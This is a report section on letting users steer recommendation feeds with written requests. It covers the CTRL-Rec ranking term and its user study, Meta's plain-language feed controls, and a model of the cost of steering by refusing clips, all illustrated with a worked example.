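Surveys ask about whatever the company wants to know. A request lets the user decide what matters, and language models have made free-form requests practical. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one term to the usual ranking formula:

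new score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

The weight w sets how much the request counts relative to what the platform has learned from behaviour. In the example at the start of this report, the kitchen accidents scored 0.91 for Marta and the gear lesson scored 0.75. Suppose she writes that she wants to learn to repair her bicycle, and the lesson scores 0.90 for fit with this request while the accidents score 0.05. The lesson then ranks first if w is above about 0.19.

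A language model could judge directly how well an item fits a request, but it would have to consider every item for every request. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model produce 220,000 sample judgements about films and trained a smaller system to imitate them. This system turns each request and each item into a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to estimate the fit. The platform can prepare the items' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one short computation. The platform can then use the request to choose which items to gather, which matters because re-ranking a pool of accident clips can't add a gear lesson to it.

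In one test, a language model wrote requests for pairs of MovieLens users, aiming to make one user's recommendations resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the gap between the two sets of recommendations, and adding the requests cut the remaining gap by roughly 30% to 45%.

They also asked 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, to spend eight minutes looking for good recommendations using only filters and eight minutes using both filters and written requests.

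| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked as interesting were not statistically significant. Participants felt better served even though their "likes" hardly changed, so a platform that judged the feature by engagement would have seen no benefit. But the participants were film enthusiasts who had agreed to spend half an hour on the study. The study doesn't show how many people would write requests at home, or whether they would be glad of the results a month later.

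Facebook introduced controls of this kind in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. According to Trattner, Meta says the feed can respond within the same session but combines the instructions with its existing signals.

Combining them creates a problem if Marta's later behaviour contradicts her request. Suppose she asks for no more accident clips, and the platform subtracts 0.3 from their score, lowering it from 0.91 to 0.61, below the lesson's. If she then gives in and watches a few that still appear, and the predicted chance that she finishes one rises from 0.80 to 0.95, their score rises to 0.76 and they rank first again, even though she never withdrew her request.

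Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" could remain adjustable. In practice, durations vary widely. On Threads, another Meta service, users can change their feed for three days by writing a public post addressed to "Dear Algo", according to Meta (2026). That is too short for someone trying to break a habit, though it suits someone following a tournament.

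If a user's request is meant to correct a slow signal, the platform should probably treat it as a limit that the user's behaviour can't override. But people also change their minds without updating their settings, so the platform could ask after a month whether the request still stands, instead of inferring the answer from clicks.

### What it costs to steer a feed

Without a reliable way to state a preference, Marta can steer her feed only by refusing clips. In the model of Shirali, the critical horizon beyond which this is worthwhile depends on L, the value of a lesson to her, and A, the value of an accident clip. When most other users' behaviour favours the clips, she will refuse them only if her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, is longer than

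L / (L − A)

If the platform adds a button that costs her a small effort e to press, the horizon falls to

(L − mA + e) / (L − A)

where m is the time she would spend on a lesson divided by the time she would spend on a clip. With lessons of four minutes and clips that hold her for ten, m is 0.4. The table assumes that a lesson is worth 5 to her and that pressing the button costs 0.1.

| Value of a clip | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
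|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 4.9 | 50 | 31 |

The button helps because Marta would otherwise have to refuse every clip to show what kind of user she is. She can instead press the button each time and still open nearly 40% of the clips. The button helps least in the first row, where the clips are so poor that she loses little entertainment by refusing them.

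Steering is also easier when more users share her preferences. If enough of them prefer lessons, she can influence the feed by skipping only some of the clips, no matter how short her horizon is. A user with unusual tastes bears more of the burden of steering.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, so the model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how long real steering would take. Its most troubling implication is that the users who look least far ahead, and so may most need a different feed, are the least likely to make the effort to steer. Prompting them may help, since most participants used time limits when Allcott and colleagues offered them. A platform could ask Marta once, at a quiet moment, what she would like to see less of, and act on her answer without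 making her repeat it every evening.
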